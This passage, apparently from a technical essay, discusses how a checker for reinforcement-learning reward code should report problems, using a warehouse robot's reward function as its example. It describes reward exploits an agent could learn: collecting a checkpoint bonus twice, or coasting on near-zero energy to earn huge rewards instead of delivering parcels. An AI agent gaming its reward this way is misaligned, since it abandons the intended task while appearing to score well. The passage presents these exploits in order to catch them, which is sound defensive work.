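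SpecGuard's more useful feature is the inconclusive verdict. The judge could also have given this verdict but never did, and it marked 40 per cent of the corrupted tasks as consistent. A reward checker should record when it cannot reach a conclusion, so that the audit's reader knows which code still needs attention.

### Marks of intent, baselines and stable results

Researchers need a way to tell the checker that unusual code is deliberate. Coverity's users could mark a report as intentional, which silences it. A statement that the checker can use and the training program can test would be safer:

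```python
assume(0 <= s.tilt <= 20)      # limit in the simulator
```

With this line, the checker would drop its report on the tilt term. During training, the program could check that the statement holds at every step and record any violation. Astrée accepts similar statements from engineers (inferred by analogy), but checking them throughout training is untested for reward code.

Some intentions can't be checked against the simulator. An author who wants a penalty of 1,000 points can only mark it as intended, and might mistakenly mark the repeatable bonus the same way. The checker should require a reason for each such mark and show the marks again in the audit before an expensive run, though this approach is untested.

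In its everyday comments, a reward checker should use a baseline to leave out old reports, as Coverity's customers did, so that its first run does not overwhelm the author with reports (inferred by analogy). The audit should ignore the baseline, because an old reward function may never have been used with an agent capable of exploiting it (untested).

A research group can keep its results stable by using one version of a checker for a whole project and trying any new version before the next large run (inferred by analogy).

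Checkers that use language models can give different results even without an upgrade. Rajan ran the same attack on 49 tasks three times and found 28, 29 and 28 tasks that accepted a change differing from the reference solution. The published counts imply that 35 tasks were found in at least one run, but only 21 in all three. Saving each failing example and rerunning it would keep a known fault on the list even when a later attack misses it, though this is untested.

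### Where the five example reports would go

The table applies these choices to the warehouse robot's reward function.

| Report | Reader | When | Attached to the report | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Division by zero | Author | On the edit; again before an expensive run if unresolved | Actions that lead to a step with zero energy | Inferred by analogy |
| Repeatable bonus | Author, then the audit's reader if the author dismisses it | On the edit; again before an expensive run if unresolved | Actions that collect the bonus twice | Example supported by a record; timing inferred by analogy |
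| Dead branch | Person starting the run | Before an expensive run | The switch `SMOOTH` and its current value | Inferred by analogy |
| Extreme value | Nobody while the tilt limit holds | If the simulator exceeds 20 degrees | The stated limit and the recorded tilt | Inferred by analogy |
| Outsized penalty | Audit's reader | Before an expensive run | The author's reason for the amount | Untested |

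The report on the division should also mention very small divisors. A common repair is to add a tiny constant to the energy, which prevents division by zero but still allows very large rewards. If the constant is a millionth of a joule, a robot that rolls 0.1 meters on 0.0001 joules still earns about 990 points, nearly a hundred times the checkpoint bonus, so an agent could learn to coast instead of delivering parcels.

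While editing, the author would receive two reports, both true, instead of five, three of them unwelcome. This is weak evidence for the routing, since the example came with the right answers. In practice, the checker might fail to find actions that collect the bonus twice, because an untrained robot may never reach the checkpoint. The author would then not receive the most valuable report until the audit. Starting the search from states recorded in an earlier agent's episodes might avoid the delay, but a new project has no such recordings.
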